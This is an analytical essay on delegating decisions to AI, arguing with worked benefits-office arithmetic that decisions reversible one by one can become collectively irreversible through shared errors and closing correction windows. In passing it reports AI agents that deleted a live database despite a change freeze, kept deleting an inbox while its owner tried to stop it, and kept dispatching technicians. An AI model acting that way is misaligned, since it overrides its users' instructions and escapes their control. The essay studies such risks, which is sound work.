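# Why individually reversible decisions can be collectively irreversible

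## Handing over reversible decisions first

Delegation to AI means letting an AI system take decisions that people used to take, from small ones like sorting a company's general inbox to weighty ones like ruling on welfare claims. It goes further than assistance. A caseworker who reads a model's summary of a claim before ruling on it is being assisted, but an office where the model's ruling takes effect unless somebody objects has delegated the decision. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind similarly distinguish delegating from merely splitting work into pieces, because delegating also transfers authority and responsibility for the result.

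Organisations usually hand over a kind of decision and let the system handle every instance. A *decision class* is all the decisions of one kind that the same procedure makes, such as one model's decisions on benefit claims. If two regional offices use different models on similar claims, they have two classes, and a fault in one model should not affect the other office's claims. The procedure need not involve machine learning, since a fixed formula or a line in a staff manual can also settle thousands of cases.

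The *delegation order* is the sequence in which people hand over different kinds of decisions to AI. A tax office might first let a model update addresses, then let it waive small penalties for late filing, and leave accusations of fraud to its own staff for years or permanently.

### Three tests for what goes first

Advice on which decisions to hand over first is mostly based on stakes, verifiability and reversibility. Stakes are the harm a wrong decision does, which is why a family will let a phone choose the music for a car journey but want a doctor to choose the dose of a heart drug. Verifiability is how easily somebody can check the answer. Anyone can add up a restaurant bill again, but nobody can quickly check a prediction about which of two job applicants will do better over five years. Reversibility is whether somebody can undo the effect. A secretary can usually move a dental appointment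 back after putting it on the wrong day, but can't recover a box of old letters after throwing it out.

Of the three tests, reversibility especially appeals to people who are unsure how good the AI system is. The stakes test requires foresight about what a mistake would do, and the verifiability test requires a way of checking answers. An organisation that can undo a decision seems to need much less of either in advance, because it can let the system try, look at the results, and put back whatever went wrong. The reversible-first rule is therefore to begin with decisions that people can undo and move on to the others as experience builds up.

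### Where the rule comes from and who uses it

The popular version of this idea comes from Jeff Bezos, then chief executive of Amazon, in his letter to shareholders for 2015, which the trade magazine Retail Week printed in full. He described some decisions as one-way doors, because anyone who walks through and dislikes the other side cannot get back. He called these Type 1 decisions and wanted them made slowly, with much consultation. He considered most decisions two-way doors, or Type 2, which small groups or individuals with good judgment should make quickly. He complained that big companies tend to use the slow process for everything and stop inventing.

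In the next year's letter, which Amazon hosts as *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?*, Bezos repeated that reversible decisions can use a light process, because "so what if you're wrong?" He added that a company that moves this quickly must also be good at recognising and correcting bad decisions. In a footnote to the first letter, copied in Old School Value's *Jeff Bezos Letter Better than Warren Buffett’s?*, he described the opposite mistake of using the light process for Type 1 decisions. Companies that make a habit of it, he wrote, "go extinct before they get large". The rule therefore depends on sorting decisions correctly, and his examples are decisions that a manager takes once, such as whether to open a new line of business or back a television programme. His successor, Andy Jassy, called the rule a "long-held philosophy" in Amazon's letter for 2024.

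Tomašev and colleagues, writing on AI, make the same idea more precise by listing eleven characteristics of a task that bear on whether and how to delegate it. The list includes the three tests, with stakes called "criticality", as well as characteristics such as complexity, duration, cost and the background knowledge the task requires. They define reversibility as the degree to which a task's effects can be undone. They count executing a financial trade, deleting a database and sending an email to an outsider as irreversible, and drafting the email or flagging a database entry as reversible. Irreversible tasks, they argue, call for tighter control over who holds authority and who answers for the outcome. The list does not include how many times the same system will carry out the task.

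*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) covers only AI systems that write software, defend it, and probe it for weaknesses. Ghanem grades each action by its consequence, its reversibility, how little time there is to decide, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could tamper with the inputs. Reversibility is the most important of the five "because reversibility converts an error into a cost". The grades limit how independently a machine may act. It may act without supervision only if the action can be undone automatically and quickly, the possible harm is small, an independent check exists, and attackers have little influence. One level down, it may act alone within limits that a responsible person has set beforehand, for instance by blocking a suspicious internet source with a block that expires by itself.

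Ghanem also gives the strongest kind of case for the rule. In 2025 a coding agent, an AI system that carries out programming work through a series of its own actions, deleted a company's live database although its users had declared a freeze on changes. The data was recovered from a stored snapshot of the system. For a single destructive act, it seems right that being able to undo the damage protects people even when the AI system ignores their instructions.

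Software can apply the rule to each action as it comes up. *Can You Undo It? (2026)* describes a program that sorts each action an agent proposes into one of five recovery classes and, by default, requires a person's approval for any action in the upper three.

### What a count of single actions leaves out

Nearly everything that AI agents do at present would pass the reversibility test, judging by the figures in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from the traffic of customers who build their own products on those models. A tool call is one action that a model takes through other software, such as running code, changing a record or sending a message. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, and the typical example was an email to a customer.

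Claude made these ratings, and for privacy reasons Anthropic's staff could not read the underlying data to check them by hand. They also could not always tell a real action from a simulated one. Close to half the calls came from software engineering, where people routinely keep old versions of their work, so the share might be different in a hospital or a benefits office. Anthropic disclosed these limits and warned that its reassuring averages could hide riskier uses.

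A limit that matters more for the question of reversal is that Anthropic analysed each call in isolation, since it had no reliable way of linking the calls that belonged to one piece of work. Suppose that 50,000 of the sampled calls changed customer records, and that a clerk could correct any one of them in a minute. The changes may have come from thousands of unrelated agents, a few of which made various mistakes, or from a single agent that swapped the day and the month in every date. A rater who looks at one change at a time will mark each of them reversible in both cases, so the share of irreversible calls will be the same. A bigger sample wouldn't help, because the two cases differ in what the calls have in common, which nobody can see in a single call.

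### Shared error

If a thousand clerks each rule on a hundred benefit claims and get one in a hundred wrong on average, about 1,000 of the 100,000 rulings will be wrong, but the errors will be scattered. One clerk misreads a payslip. Another misunderstands the rule on savings and gets a dozen claims wrong, while a colleague applies it properly. Some mistakes favour the claimant and some favour the office. When two clerks rule differently on similar claims, their supervisor also has a hint that one of them is wrong.

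If one model decides all 100,000 claims with the same error rate, it may still get about 1,000 wrong, but those errors could easily have a single cause. For example, the model might treat a one-off payment of back wages as regular monthly income. Everyone with back wages would then lose money, and no one else would be deciding similar claims differently. This is a *shared error*, a mistake that recurs across many decisions because one model or rule made them all.

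Shared error also makes the number of mistakes much harder to predict. If each of $N$ decisions goes wrong with probability $p$, and the mistakes in any two of them have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the total number of mistakes is

$$Np(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)\rho].$$

With 100,000 claims, a 1% error rate and no correlation, the standard deviation is about 31, so the office can count on between 900 and 1,100 wrong rulings. If the correlation rises to just 0.01, the standard deviation becomes about 995. The average is still 1,000, but some periods now have few errors, while in others several thousand claims go wrong together. A trial run that falls in a period with few errors will look excellent.

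People share errors too. A wrong sentence in the training manual reaches all thousand desks. Ghanem recalls an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs, written separately to the same specification, failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Shared errors have one advantage over scattered ones, because whoever finds the cause can fix it in one place and may be able to list the claims it affected.

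Dividing the work among models from different companies is an obvious precaution, but the models may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and those of 349 models to a second set of 12,032. When two models both got a question in the first set wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the one time in three expected from guessing among the wrong options. In the second set, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% from guessing. Models from the same company matched more often, but more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

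Exam questions often have one tempting wrong option that would also draw human candidates, so the figures don't establish that models err more alike than people do. Kim and colleagues also ran a simulation closer to real decisions, in which up to 20 firms used language models to rank the same applicants for the same job and each interviewed its top quarter. With 20 firms, each using a model picked at random, about a fifth of the applicants got no interview anywhere. Had the firms ranked at random, the share would have been 0.3%. Some of that gap doesn't come from error, since 20 perfect judges of the same job would turn away the same three quarters of the applicants. Still, the comparison shows that having 20 employers adds little to an applicant's chances when their software tends to favor the same people.

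Newer models' errors do not clearly overlap less than those of older models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law? (2026)* reports that models which missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Voting worked better in a programming experiment cited by Ghanem, where a majority of three AI-written versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. Mixing models therefore helps, but how much depends on the task. Decisions in the same class are normally made by copies of one model working from the same instructions, so there is far less to make them differ.

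Ghanem discusses at length the risk of models failing together, but treats it as a problem of verifiability. An action scores worse if the model checking it has the same blind spots as the model that took it. The reversibility grade still describes a single action, although some of the recommended safeguards also limit volume, such as a cap on how fast the machine may block internet sources. The reversible-first rule increases volume, because decisions that look easy to undo get light scrutiny, which allows one model to make hundreds of thousands of them. Bezos's condition, that people recognise and correct bad decisions quickly, then has to hold for all of those decisions at once.

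A class of decisions can be collectively irreversible even if people could undo any one of them in minutes. This happens when they cannot correct most of the wrong decisions in time to restore what was lost. Five limits on reversal cause this: people notice the fault late, they have too few staff to reopen the cases, later decisions depend on the earlier ones, the harm grows in the meantime, and those affected lose trust that correcting the record may not restore.

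## What it means to undo a decision

An office that claims to have reversed a decision may have stopped the procedure that made the decision, revoked the decision itself, restored what the affected person lost, or compensated them for the loss. It can easily do one of these without the others.

Suppose Dana receives £600 towards her rent on the first of each month. In late February the office's model misclassifies a one-off payment of back wages as regular income and cancels her benefit. She falls behind on the rent, and on 20 May her landlord lets her flat to somebody else. In early June the office finds out that the model has been making this error.

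*Stopping* means preventing new wrong decisions. After the office switches the model off on 3 June, nobody else loses a benefit because of back wages, but Dana's benefit stays cancelled.

*Revoking* a decision means withdrawing it so that it no longer has force. On 10 June a caseworker corrects Dana's income and reinstates the benefit, which takes about ten minutes. Her next payment arrives on 1 July. People who call a decision easy to undo often have only this step in mind.

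*Restoration* means returning the affected person or system to the state it would have been in without the decision. The office owes Dana the four payments she missed, a total of £2,400, and the interest on anything she borrowed in the meantime. Paying these returns her finances to roughly where they would have been, but it doesn't get her flat back.

*Compensation* means giving something in place of what can't be restored. The office could pay for the move, cover any increase in her rent, and add a sum for the distress. Dana may think this is fair, but she will still be living somewhere else.

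How much the office can restore depends on when it acts. The *correction window* is the time within which correcting a decision still restores what the person lost, and one decision can have several windows. The window for Dana's flat closed on 20 May, two weeks before the office switched the model off, but the window for her money was still open in June. If a caseworker had reinstated the benefit and paid the arrears in early April, Dana would probably have kept the flat, and the office would have had little left to compensate.

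Restoring Dana's position means putting her in the state she would have been in without the mistake, which may differ from the state she was in just before it. If she started a better-paid job in April, her correct benefit from then on is less than £600. A caseworker who put her February record back would overpay her, and the office might later demand the excess back.

### Whether anything is strictly reversible

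Even if the office had paid Dana in April, she would have had several weeks of worry that no payment could take away. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in one direction. A man who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working never gets the afternoon back. A government can remove a new highway, but it can't change the fact that the land carried a highway in May. No act is reversible if it is described narrowly enough, so an organisation that used such descriptions couldn't follow a rule to start with its reversible decisions.

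This objection uses the word much as physics does. Thermodynamics treats irreversibility as the normal condition of real processes and complete reversibility as unattainable (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2024, *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*). Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, separates this thermodynamic sense from a medical and an economic one, and considers whether each is purely descriptive or also contains a value judgement. In economics, an investment is irreversible if the investor can't get the money back. Buying office equipment is partly irreversible in this sense, because the equipment resells for less than it cost.

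The usual reply to the objection is that people who worry about irreversibility mean it in a practical sense. Spiekermann (2022), in *Irreversible loss*, argues that the concept is not empty if we define it sensibly. Sunstein thinks it is useful to ask how much it costs to reverse an effect, and whether anyone can do so on a timescale that matters. He suggests that irreversibility is probably "a continuum, not a dichotomy". People can replant a forest at considerable expense, but nobody can bring back someone killed by air pollution.

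Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, also treats reversibility as a matter of degree, based on how long the effects last, what it costs to revoke them, and whether something else can substitute for what was there. Whether a substitute is good enough depends partly on how strictly one insists on getting the same thing back. Another flat of the same size at the same rent would serve Dana just as well as a place to sleep, but it would be a poor substitute if the old one was next door to her mother, who looked after the children. Somebody therefore has to judge what matters about the flat before deciding whether the office has restored it.

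A loss can also be irreversible but unimportant. Sunstein's example is a wisdom tooth, which never grows back but is hardly ever missed. He compares this to the law on preliminary injunctions, which are court orders that keep things as they are until the court has heard the case. The person seeking one must show that irreparable harm is likely without it, and that harm must also be serious.

In the later paper *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2018) counts a loss as irreparable if nothing can bring back the earlier state, or if what can be done isn't enough. He adds that outsiders may be unable to tell whether it is enough, which is a difficulty for any office that relies on compensation. The office can confirm that £2,400 has reached Dana's account, but it has no comparable way to confirm that a further £1,000 makes up for losing her home. Dana may feel that the money and the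 loss can't be measured on the same scale.

### Who undoes it, by when, at what cost and with what records

Because reversibility is a matter of degree, calling a decision "reversible" without saying who can reverse it and how quickly leaves out most of what one needs to know. The same decision can be easy for one party to reverse and hard or impossible for another. A caseworker can reinstate Dana's benefit in ten minutes. Dana can't reinstate it herself, and if nobody answers her calls she may need an appeal that takes months. The model may have permission to cancel benefits but not to reinstate them.

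The time limit matters as much. Buhr and colleagues reviewed 91 scientific articles in which irreversibility or reversibility played a central part, and found that 74.7% gave no definition. In some articles, irreversibility meant a final loss, such as extinction, and in others it meant that recovery would take too long for some human purpose. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines it in the second way. It calls a changed state irreversible on a given timescale if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the timescale of interest. That timescale might be centuries for a glacier, while for Dana's tenancy it was the time her landlord was willing to wait.

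Cost can make a decision final even when everyone agrees that it could be reversed. Buhr and colleagues note that people who call an environmental change irreversible may in effect be deciding that reversing it is too expensive, and that public support can also affect this judgment. A benefits office might likewise decide that reopening claims for less than £20 is too expensive. Its decisions on those claims would then be final for the claimants, even though the office could still correct them.

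Records are easier to overlook because people don't notice they are missing until somebody needs them. If the office's system keeps Dana's old income figures, the caseworker can see at once what the model changed. If the system overwrites them, the caseworker has to ask her for payslips, which she may have lost when she moved.

How fully someone can undo closing a browser tab depends on such details. For *Can You Undo It?*, Deepak Waghmare and Shaad Sufi typed drafts into web forms, closed the tab and reopened it. An unsaved draft in a plain text box came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested but not in Safari. An unsaved draft in an editor with formatting didn't come back in any of the three. When the page had saved the text after every change, the draft came back in all three. The drafts were artificial and the browsers ran in different configurations, so the results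 don't show which browser restores drafts best.

### Five classes of recovery

*Can You Undo It?* attempts to turn these conditions into a rating. Its program uses five classes, each of which describes what it takes to recover from a single action and suggests how freely an AI agent may take it.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside the agent | Act alone |
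| R1, restorable | The agent can write back a recorded earlier state that no outsider has seen change | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or spend from a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or effort without a known limit; includes changes to access and physical things | Ask each time |
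| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate for the effect, as with disclosed information | Never act alone |

In a benefits office, looking up a claim would be R0. Editing a private draft note would be R1 if the system kept the earlier version. Emailing a claimant's medical history to the wrong person would be R4, because deleting the message doesn't make the recipient forget it.

An action is exactly restorable only if it meets three conditions. The system must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever acted must already have the authority to restore that state without help. No outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. A log of past actions can meet the first condition even when the other two are not met.

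Dana's case might pass the records test, but it fails the authority test if the model can't reinstate what it cancels, and it fails the outsiders test once the landlord doesn't receive the rent. Waghmare and Sufi use a convention that could hide this last failure. They rate a message deliberately sent to an outsider as R4, but when a change merely triggers a notification, they rate only the change. A rater who follows the convention might see that a caseworker can change the benefit field back in the database and give the cancellation a low class. Another might count the missed rent as part of the action and rate it much higher. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that this boundary needs clearer guidance.

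An organisation can also make an action more reversible by preparing for it. The scheme allows a higher-rated action to count as R1 if the system saves the earlier state beforehand and confirms the save. If the save fails, the action returns to its original class. The saved copy can restore only what it contains, so backing up a private file doesn't make a payment or a disclosure reversible.

### How well the ratings hold up

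Waghmare and Sufi, with AI assistance, compiled a registry of 536 tools that agents can use, such as a tool for sending a message or editing a file. They rated 333 as R0 (changes nothing), 31 as R1, 18 as R2, 39 as R3 and 115 as R4 (irreversible). Of the 203 tools that change anything, 57% are therefore rated irreversible. This figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's finding that 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible, because the registry counts each tool once, however often agents use it, and normally rates a tool by its broadest possible effect.

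The ratings are uncertain. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148, leaving two aside for lack of evidence. His ratings matched the registry for 75 tools and were higher for 67. The disagreement was greatest for the 31 tools rated restorable (R1) in the registry. He left only one of them in R1 and moved 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about whether outsiders might see the change and who could reverse it.

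This was a weak check because Sufi is a co-author, and for 139 of the 148 tools he approved, in batches, ratings that an AI system had proposed. Waghmare and Sufi say that the 50.7% match neither measures accuracy nor proves the classes invalid. But it does suggest that "restorable" is the hardest label to apply with confidence, which is a problem for a rule that uses that label to decide what to hand over first.

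The experimenters also tested whether particular undo procedures work. In one test, an agent created a table in a database, another user added a row to it, and the experimenters then undid the agent's action by deleting the table. This returned the database exactly to its starting state, but it also deleted the other user's row. In the same way, a caseworker who put back Dana's February record would erase the new job she reported in April. A procedure that checked for later changes did not delete the table, which saved the row but left the agent's mistake in place.

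Text files gave similar results. When somebody had edited a file after the agent, restoring the saved copy erased that person's work in every trial. A method that compared the saved copy with both later versions removed the agent's edit and kept the person's, as long as the two edits were in different paragraphs. If both had changed the same line, the method left the file unchanged for a person to sort out.

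Waghmare and Sufi used small artificial files and databases on a local machine and chose cases to probe specific claims about recovery, so their tests don't measure how often undoing fails in ordinary use. They also didn't test two people writing at the same moment, and their set-up excluded outside observers, so it couldn't show the kind of harm Dana suffered. The tests are still enough to refute the assumption that an undo command makes an action safe.

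### Taking back the delegation

Undoing the decisions a model has made is also different from undoing the choice to let it make them. Bergen (2017), in *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, draws a similar distinction for nuclear power. He calls a technology reversible if society can stop developing and deploying it, and can also undo its undesirable outcomes, which may be material, institutional or symbolic. A country that closes all its reactors has met the first condition but still has the radioactive waste.

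An office that switches off its model likewise leaves the model's past decisions in place. Bezos's image of a two-way door is therefore ambiguous when a manager applies it to AI. "We can always switch it off" may be true of the delegation whether or not the decision about Dana's flat can be undone. An office can also do the reverse by correcting all the past decisions, repairing the model and continuing to use it.

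Taking back the delegation may be hard. If the office has kept its caseworkers, they can take over new claims the same morning. But if it let most of them go when it adopted the model, switching the model off leaves new claimants without any decision, and managers may keep a model they know is faulty because they have no replacement. Bergen examines how adopting a technology can lead to this kind of lock-in, and concludes that reversibility is a matter of degree that depends on the technology and its setting.

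### The time that a rating assumes

Each class from R0 to R4 describes a single call that succeeds as requested. The conditions for R1 cover the record, the authority to write it back and the absence of outside effects, but not whether anyone is available to make the correction. Under the suggested policy for R1, the agent acts and then notifies someone. This protects people only if that person reads the notification, recognises the mistake and corrects it before the correction window closes.

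For one action this is usually a fair assumption, because almost any office can find ten minutes. But the action is reversible only if someone has those ten minutes, and the rating doesn't account for that. Two offices with the same software, records and permissions would give Dana's cancellation the same class, even if one had a caseworker free in April and the other had nobody free until June.

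## Why the cost of reversal does not add up in a straight line

Multiplying the time needed for one correction by the number of mistakes can give a total that is wrong by a factor of 50. Suppose a caseworker needs half an hour to read a claim like Dana's, notice the mistake and reinstate the benefit. By this method, correcting 100 wrong cancellations would take 50 hours, and correcting 52,000 would take 26,000 hours, or about a month for 200 caseworkers.

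*Revisable by Design* (2026) adds up the cost of reversal in this straight-line way, in a setting where it works. It studies AI agents whose users change their instructions partway through a task, so that some earlier actions no longer fit. It sorts actions into classes similar to those in *Can You Undo It?* and gives each action its own cost of reversal. If a tenth of a task's actions have no exact inverse, a run of 1,000 actions will contain about 100 of them, and a run of 2,000 about 200.

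The agent in this setting has a record of its actions, knows which ones conflict with the new instructions, and can undo them itself immediately. An office that has just switched off a faulty model may know only that some of its past decisions are wrong. People have to find those decisions, and the claimants' rent comes due while they search.

### Five premises

The argument that a decision class can be collectively irreversible has five premises.

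1. One fault causes wrong decisions throughout the class.
2. The people in charge find the fault late, after the model has made a great many decisions.
3. Nobody knows which of those decisions are wrong.
4. Reversal capacity, the number of past decisions that staff can review and correct per day, stays roughly fixed however many are waiting.
5. Correction windows close while the cases wait.

If all five hold and the model has made enough decisions, staff can't correct most of the wrong ones in time. How many decisions are enough depends on the staff and the window, so the argument needs some arithmetic.

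Suppose a model makes $r$ decisions a day and is stopped $D$ working days after its first wrong decision. The office then has $rD$ decisions to review. If staff can review $K$ a day, the review takes $rD/K$ working days.

A fault adds to the cost of reversal until the agent stops, which may be some time after somebody notices the fault. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of how agents fail their users, describes how an alignment director at Meta saw an agent begin to delete her inbox and couldn't stop it from her phone. By the time she reached her computer, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. In another case, an Australian telecommunications firm's bot kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff were trying to stop it.

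### A worked example

In a hypothetical benefits office, a model decides 20,000 claims a day and gets 2% of them wrong because of a single fault. The office stops the model after 130 working days, or about six months. By then the model has made 2.6 million decisions, 52,000 of them wrong.

The office can spare 200 staff for the review, each with six useful hours a day. At half an hour a file, they can review 2,400 files a day, so the whole stock would take about 1,083 working days, or more than four years.

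Suppose the correction window is 60 working days, because most claimants can borrow or put off their landlords for about that long. On the day of the stop, the window has closed for everyone whose claim the model decided in the first 70 days. Those claims include 28,000 wrong decisions, and no number of extra staff could fully restore what those claimants lost. The other 24,000 wrong decisions are still correctable, but the window closes for another 400 of them every working day.

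The last window closes 60 working days after the stop. By then the staff can have reviewed 144,000 files. If they open only files still within the window, about 2%, or 2,880, will turn out to be wrong. So the office can restore at most 2,880 of the 52,000 people it wronged, or 5.5%. If the staff take the oldest files first, which may seem fair, they will restore nobody, because they will spend all 60 days on files from the model's first eight days, whose windows have already closed.

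When staff have no list of the wrong decisions, and review fewer files per day than the model used to decide, the share they can restore is

$$\frac{K}{r}\times\frac{W}{D},$$

where $W$ is the correction window. In the example this is 12% × 46%. The error rate doesn't appear in the formula. If the model had been wrong only 1% of the time, the office would have had 26,000 mistakes to correct, but the staff would also have come across half as many in their 60 days, and the share would still be 5.5%.

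With a complete list of the wrong decisions, the staff could correct 2,400 mistakes a day while only 400 a day ran out of time, and they would finish all 24,000 within ten working days. That is 46% of the total, still less than half, because the office stopped the model too late for the rest. This class is therefore collectively irreversible even with a complete list.

One of Ghanem's criteria for automating a single action is the ratio of the time available for the decision to the time a competent person needs to review it. Ghanem concludes that nobody can approve each action individually if the available time is shorter than the review time. A similar ratio for corrections looks excellent for one of the office's claims, since a caseworker needs half an hour and has 60 days. For the class as a whole, the staff need 1,083 days and still have 60.

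### Searching for the errors costs more than correcting them

In the example, the staff open 50 files for every wrong decision they find. Finding and correcting each mistake therefore takes them 25 hours, and they spend 24.5 of those hours reading claims that the model decided correctly. In general, if a review takes $c$ hours and a share $p$ of the decisions are wrong, finding and correcting one mistake takes $c/p$ hours.

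With a more accurate model, each mistake takes longer to find. At an error rate of 0.2%, there would be only 5,200 wrong decisions, but the staff would still need 1.3 million hours to read the whole stock, or 250 hours for each mistake found. The office might reasonably decide that this isn't worth doing, and the mistakes would then be final.

Something like this happened after the American foreclosure crisis, though the errors were made by people at mortgage companies, without AI. In 2011 and 2012 regulators required 16 mortgage servicers, the companies that collect payments and handle foreclosures, to hire consultants to search their foreclosure files for errors and to compensate the borrowers they had harmed. A full review of one file could take 50 hours, according to the trade publication DSNews. HuffPost's *GAO Foreclosure Report Finds Bank Regulators Failed To Provide 'Key Oversight'*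 reports that the consultants had charged nearly $2 billion by the time the reviews stopped. Two members of Congress calculated that this was roughly $20,000 a loan.

Finishing the foreclosure file reviews would have taken two more years and cost the banks about $4.6 billion, according to RealEstateRama's account of findings by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress. GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2014) reports that in 2013 the regulators ended the reviews for all but one servicer and had those companies pay $3.9 billion in cash to about 4.4 million borrowers instead. GAO found that when the regulators negotiated the sum, they considered both the projected cost of finishing the reviews and what borrowers would have received through the reviews.

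It is hard to say whether borrowers did better this way. A spokesman for one regulator told HuffPost that the reviews would have paid out much less, but GAO's figure for a more thorough review was up to $5.4 billion, according to RealEstateRama. HuffPost reported that the consultants had finished only 14% of the files, so nobody could reliably estimate how many borrowers had a claim.

Finding past errors sometimes costs less than correcting them. In 2021 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions was looking for people, most of them women, whom it had underpaid for years because its staff had misapplied complicated pension rules by hand. *Bereaved families may miss out on underpaid state pension refunds* (2021), by the consumer organisation Which?, reports that the department expected to review 400,000 cases with 544 staff at a cost of £24.3 million. *Investigation into underpayments of State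 Pension* (2021), by the National Audit Office, which audits British government spending, estimates that about 134,000 people were owed just over £1 billion, but calls these figures highly uncertain. If they are right, staff would open about three files for each underpaid pensioner, and the search would cost about £180 per pensioner found, against average arrears of nearly £7,900.

The two sums aren't quite comparable, because the arrears are money the pensioners should have had anyway. The department still spent most of its staff time on people it had paid correctly. But it had to check only three files per error, not 50, because it could limit the search to groups at risk, such as widows and people over 80.

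In the invented office, a rough filter would be nearly as good as a complete list. Suppose the fault mostly affects claims that mention a one-off payment, and that these make up a tenth of all claims but contain nine tenths of the mistakes. The model decided 2,000 such claims a day and the staff can review 2,400, so they can review them faster than the windows close. They would correct about 21,600 mistakes, or 42% of the total, compared with 46% with a complete list and 5.5% with no list. In the foreclosure reviews, the Federal Reserve similarly had consultants read every file in the categories where it thought harm was more likely, such as those of borrowers who had a complete loan modification request pending.

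### Where the premises fail

If one fault is responsible, it is more likely that someone can tell which decisions are wrong. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) make a similar point in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, in defence of algorithmic monoculture, the use of a single algorithm for all decisions of one type. They suggest that monoculture might make discrimination and other faults easier to detect and eliminate, because the outcomes come directly from one algorithm's ranking. If many firms use different algorithms, the outcomes also depend on how the rankings interact and on which firm hires first.

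Hedden and Raghavan, who mainly discuss hiring, reject the common objection that a shared algorithm shuts more people out of work. With a fixed number of jobs, the same number of candidates go without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. In their smallest example, two firms each hire one person from three candidates. If the rankings are random, each candidate is left without a job in 2 of the 6 possible shared rankings and 12 of the 36 possible pairs of separate rankings, which is a third in both cases.

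This answer doesn't apply to the benefits office, because the office has no fixed number of benefits to hand out. When the model wrongly cancels Dana's benefit, nobody else gets it. People whom a bank or a salon wrongly turns away can often fix the mistake by going to another one, although *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) points out that this protects them much less when the providers make the same errors. A benefits office usually has no competitors, so it has to do all the correcting itself.

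A backlog can grow this large without a shared fault. A thousand careless clerks who got 2% of the same claims wrong would leave the same 52,000 mistakes, and the affected claims would be harder to list. But a shared fault can make the number of mistakes jump from the usual few to tens of thousands without any change in the average quality of such models, as the earlier calculation with correlated errors showed.

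The fault doesn't run for long if claimants notice it at once and someone connects their complaints. If the model sent every letter in the wrong language, the office would hear about it the same morning. In the example, a stop within seven working days would let the staff review everything in time, even without a list. Connecting the complaints can be harder than noticing the fault. According to Holyrood, the NAO's criticisms of British pension officials included that they had corrected single errors without checking for a common cause.

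Staff can draw up a list only if the fault follows a pattern in the records. If the claims database has a field for one-off payments, a clerk can extract the suspect claims in an afternoon. The clerk can't do this if the model misread something in the claimants' letters and the office kept only the final decisions. A model's written reasons for its decisions are a poor substitute. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), on how American law should treat government agencies' use of AI, warns that language models can produce plausible explanations that don't reflect what drove the decision. The office could search the model's explanations for "back wages" and still miss many people in Dana's position.

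An organisation can also increase its capacity to reverse decisions. The British pension review was going to take more than six years, according to Consilio's *UK pensioners underpaid*, an adviser's newsletter, until a minister decided to recruit more staff and the department brought the expected end forward to 2023. But the department had also moved staff from new claims, which left a large backlog of those claims, according to Financial Reporter's *134,000 people underpaid £1bn in state pensions, NAO investigation reveals*. Part of the extra capacity therefore came from making other pensioners wait longer.

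Software could also do some of the reviewing. The office could repair the model, rerun it on all 2.6 million stored claims and have people check only those where the result changes. This could take days instead of the years needed for a manual review. The office would need the original inputs and good reason to trust the repaired model, because a model that makes the same mistake will confirm the wrong decisions. Still, the rerun only has to narrow the search, which a rough filter can do well.

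An error may stay reversible for years if the loss is purely money and the person can wait for it. Some of the State Pension errors went back to 1985, and the Department for Work and Pensions could still pay the arrears with much of their value intact. But about 40,000 of the estimated 134,000 underpaid pensioners had died, and paying their heirs doesn't restore what the pensioners went without. The NAO's *Investigation into underpayment of State Pension* adds that the department doesn't usually keep records for more than four years after the death of a pensioner or their surviving spouse, so it can't say how many of the dead it underpaid.

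An organisation can lengthen the window, and *Revisable by Design* recommends doing so by arranging work so that the irreversible steps come late. If the invented office had delayed each cancellation by 60 working days, claimants would have had 120 days. With a complete list, the office would then have saved 48,000 of the 52,000. Without one, it would have saved 5,760, still only 11%. It would also have had to pay 60 more days of benefits to everyone whose benefits the model was right to cancel.

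### When the cost grows in proportion, faster or slower

The number of wrong decisions in the example grows by 400 for each day the model runs, but the number that staff can't correct in time doesn't grow in proportion to that time. In the table, only the number of days the model runs changes.

| Working days until the stop | Wrong decisions | Past correction, without a list | Past correction, with a complete list |
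|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 4,000 | 1,120 | 0 |
| 20 | 8,000 | 5,120 | 0 |
| 60 | 24,000 | 21,120 | 0 |
| 130 | 52,000 | 49,120 | 28,000 |

Without a list, the staff can save at most 2,880 people. The model makes that many mistakes in about seven days. Until then, each mistake takes up staff time and causes the claimant some worry. After that, each further mistake leaves somebody with a lasting loss. Around this point, the total harm grows faster than the number of mistakes. Running the model for 20 days instead of ten doubles the number of wrong decisions but more than quadruples the number that can no longer be corrected. Later, the harm again grows almost in proportion to the number of mistakes, because nearly every new one is beyond correction, but each now means the loss of a flat instead of half an hour of a caseworker's time.

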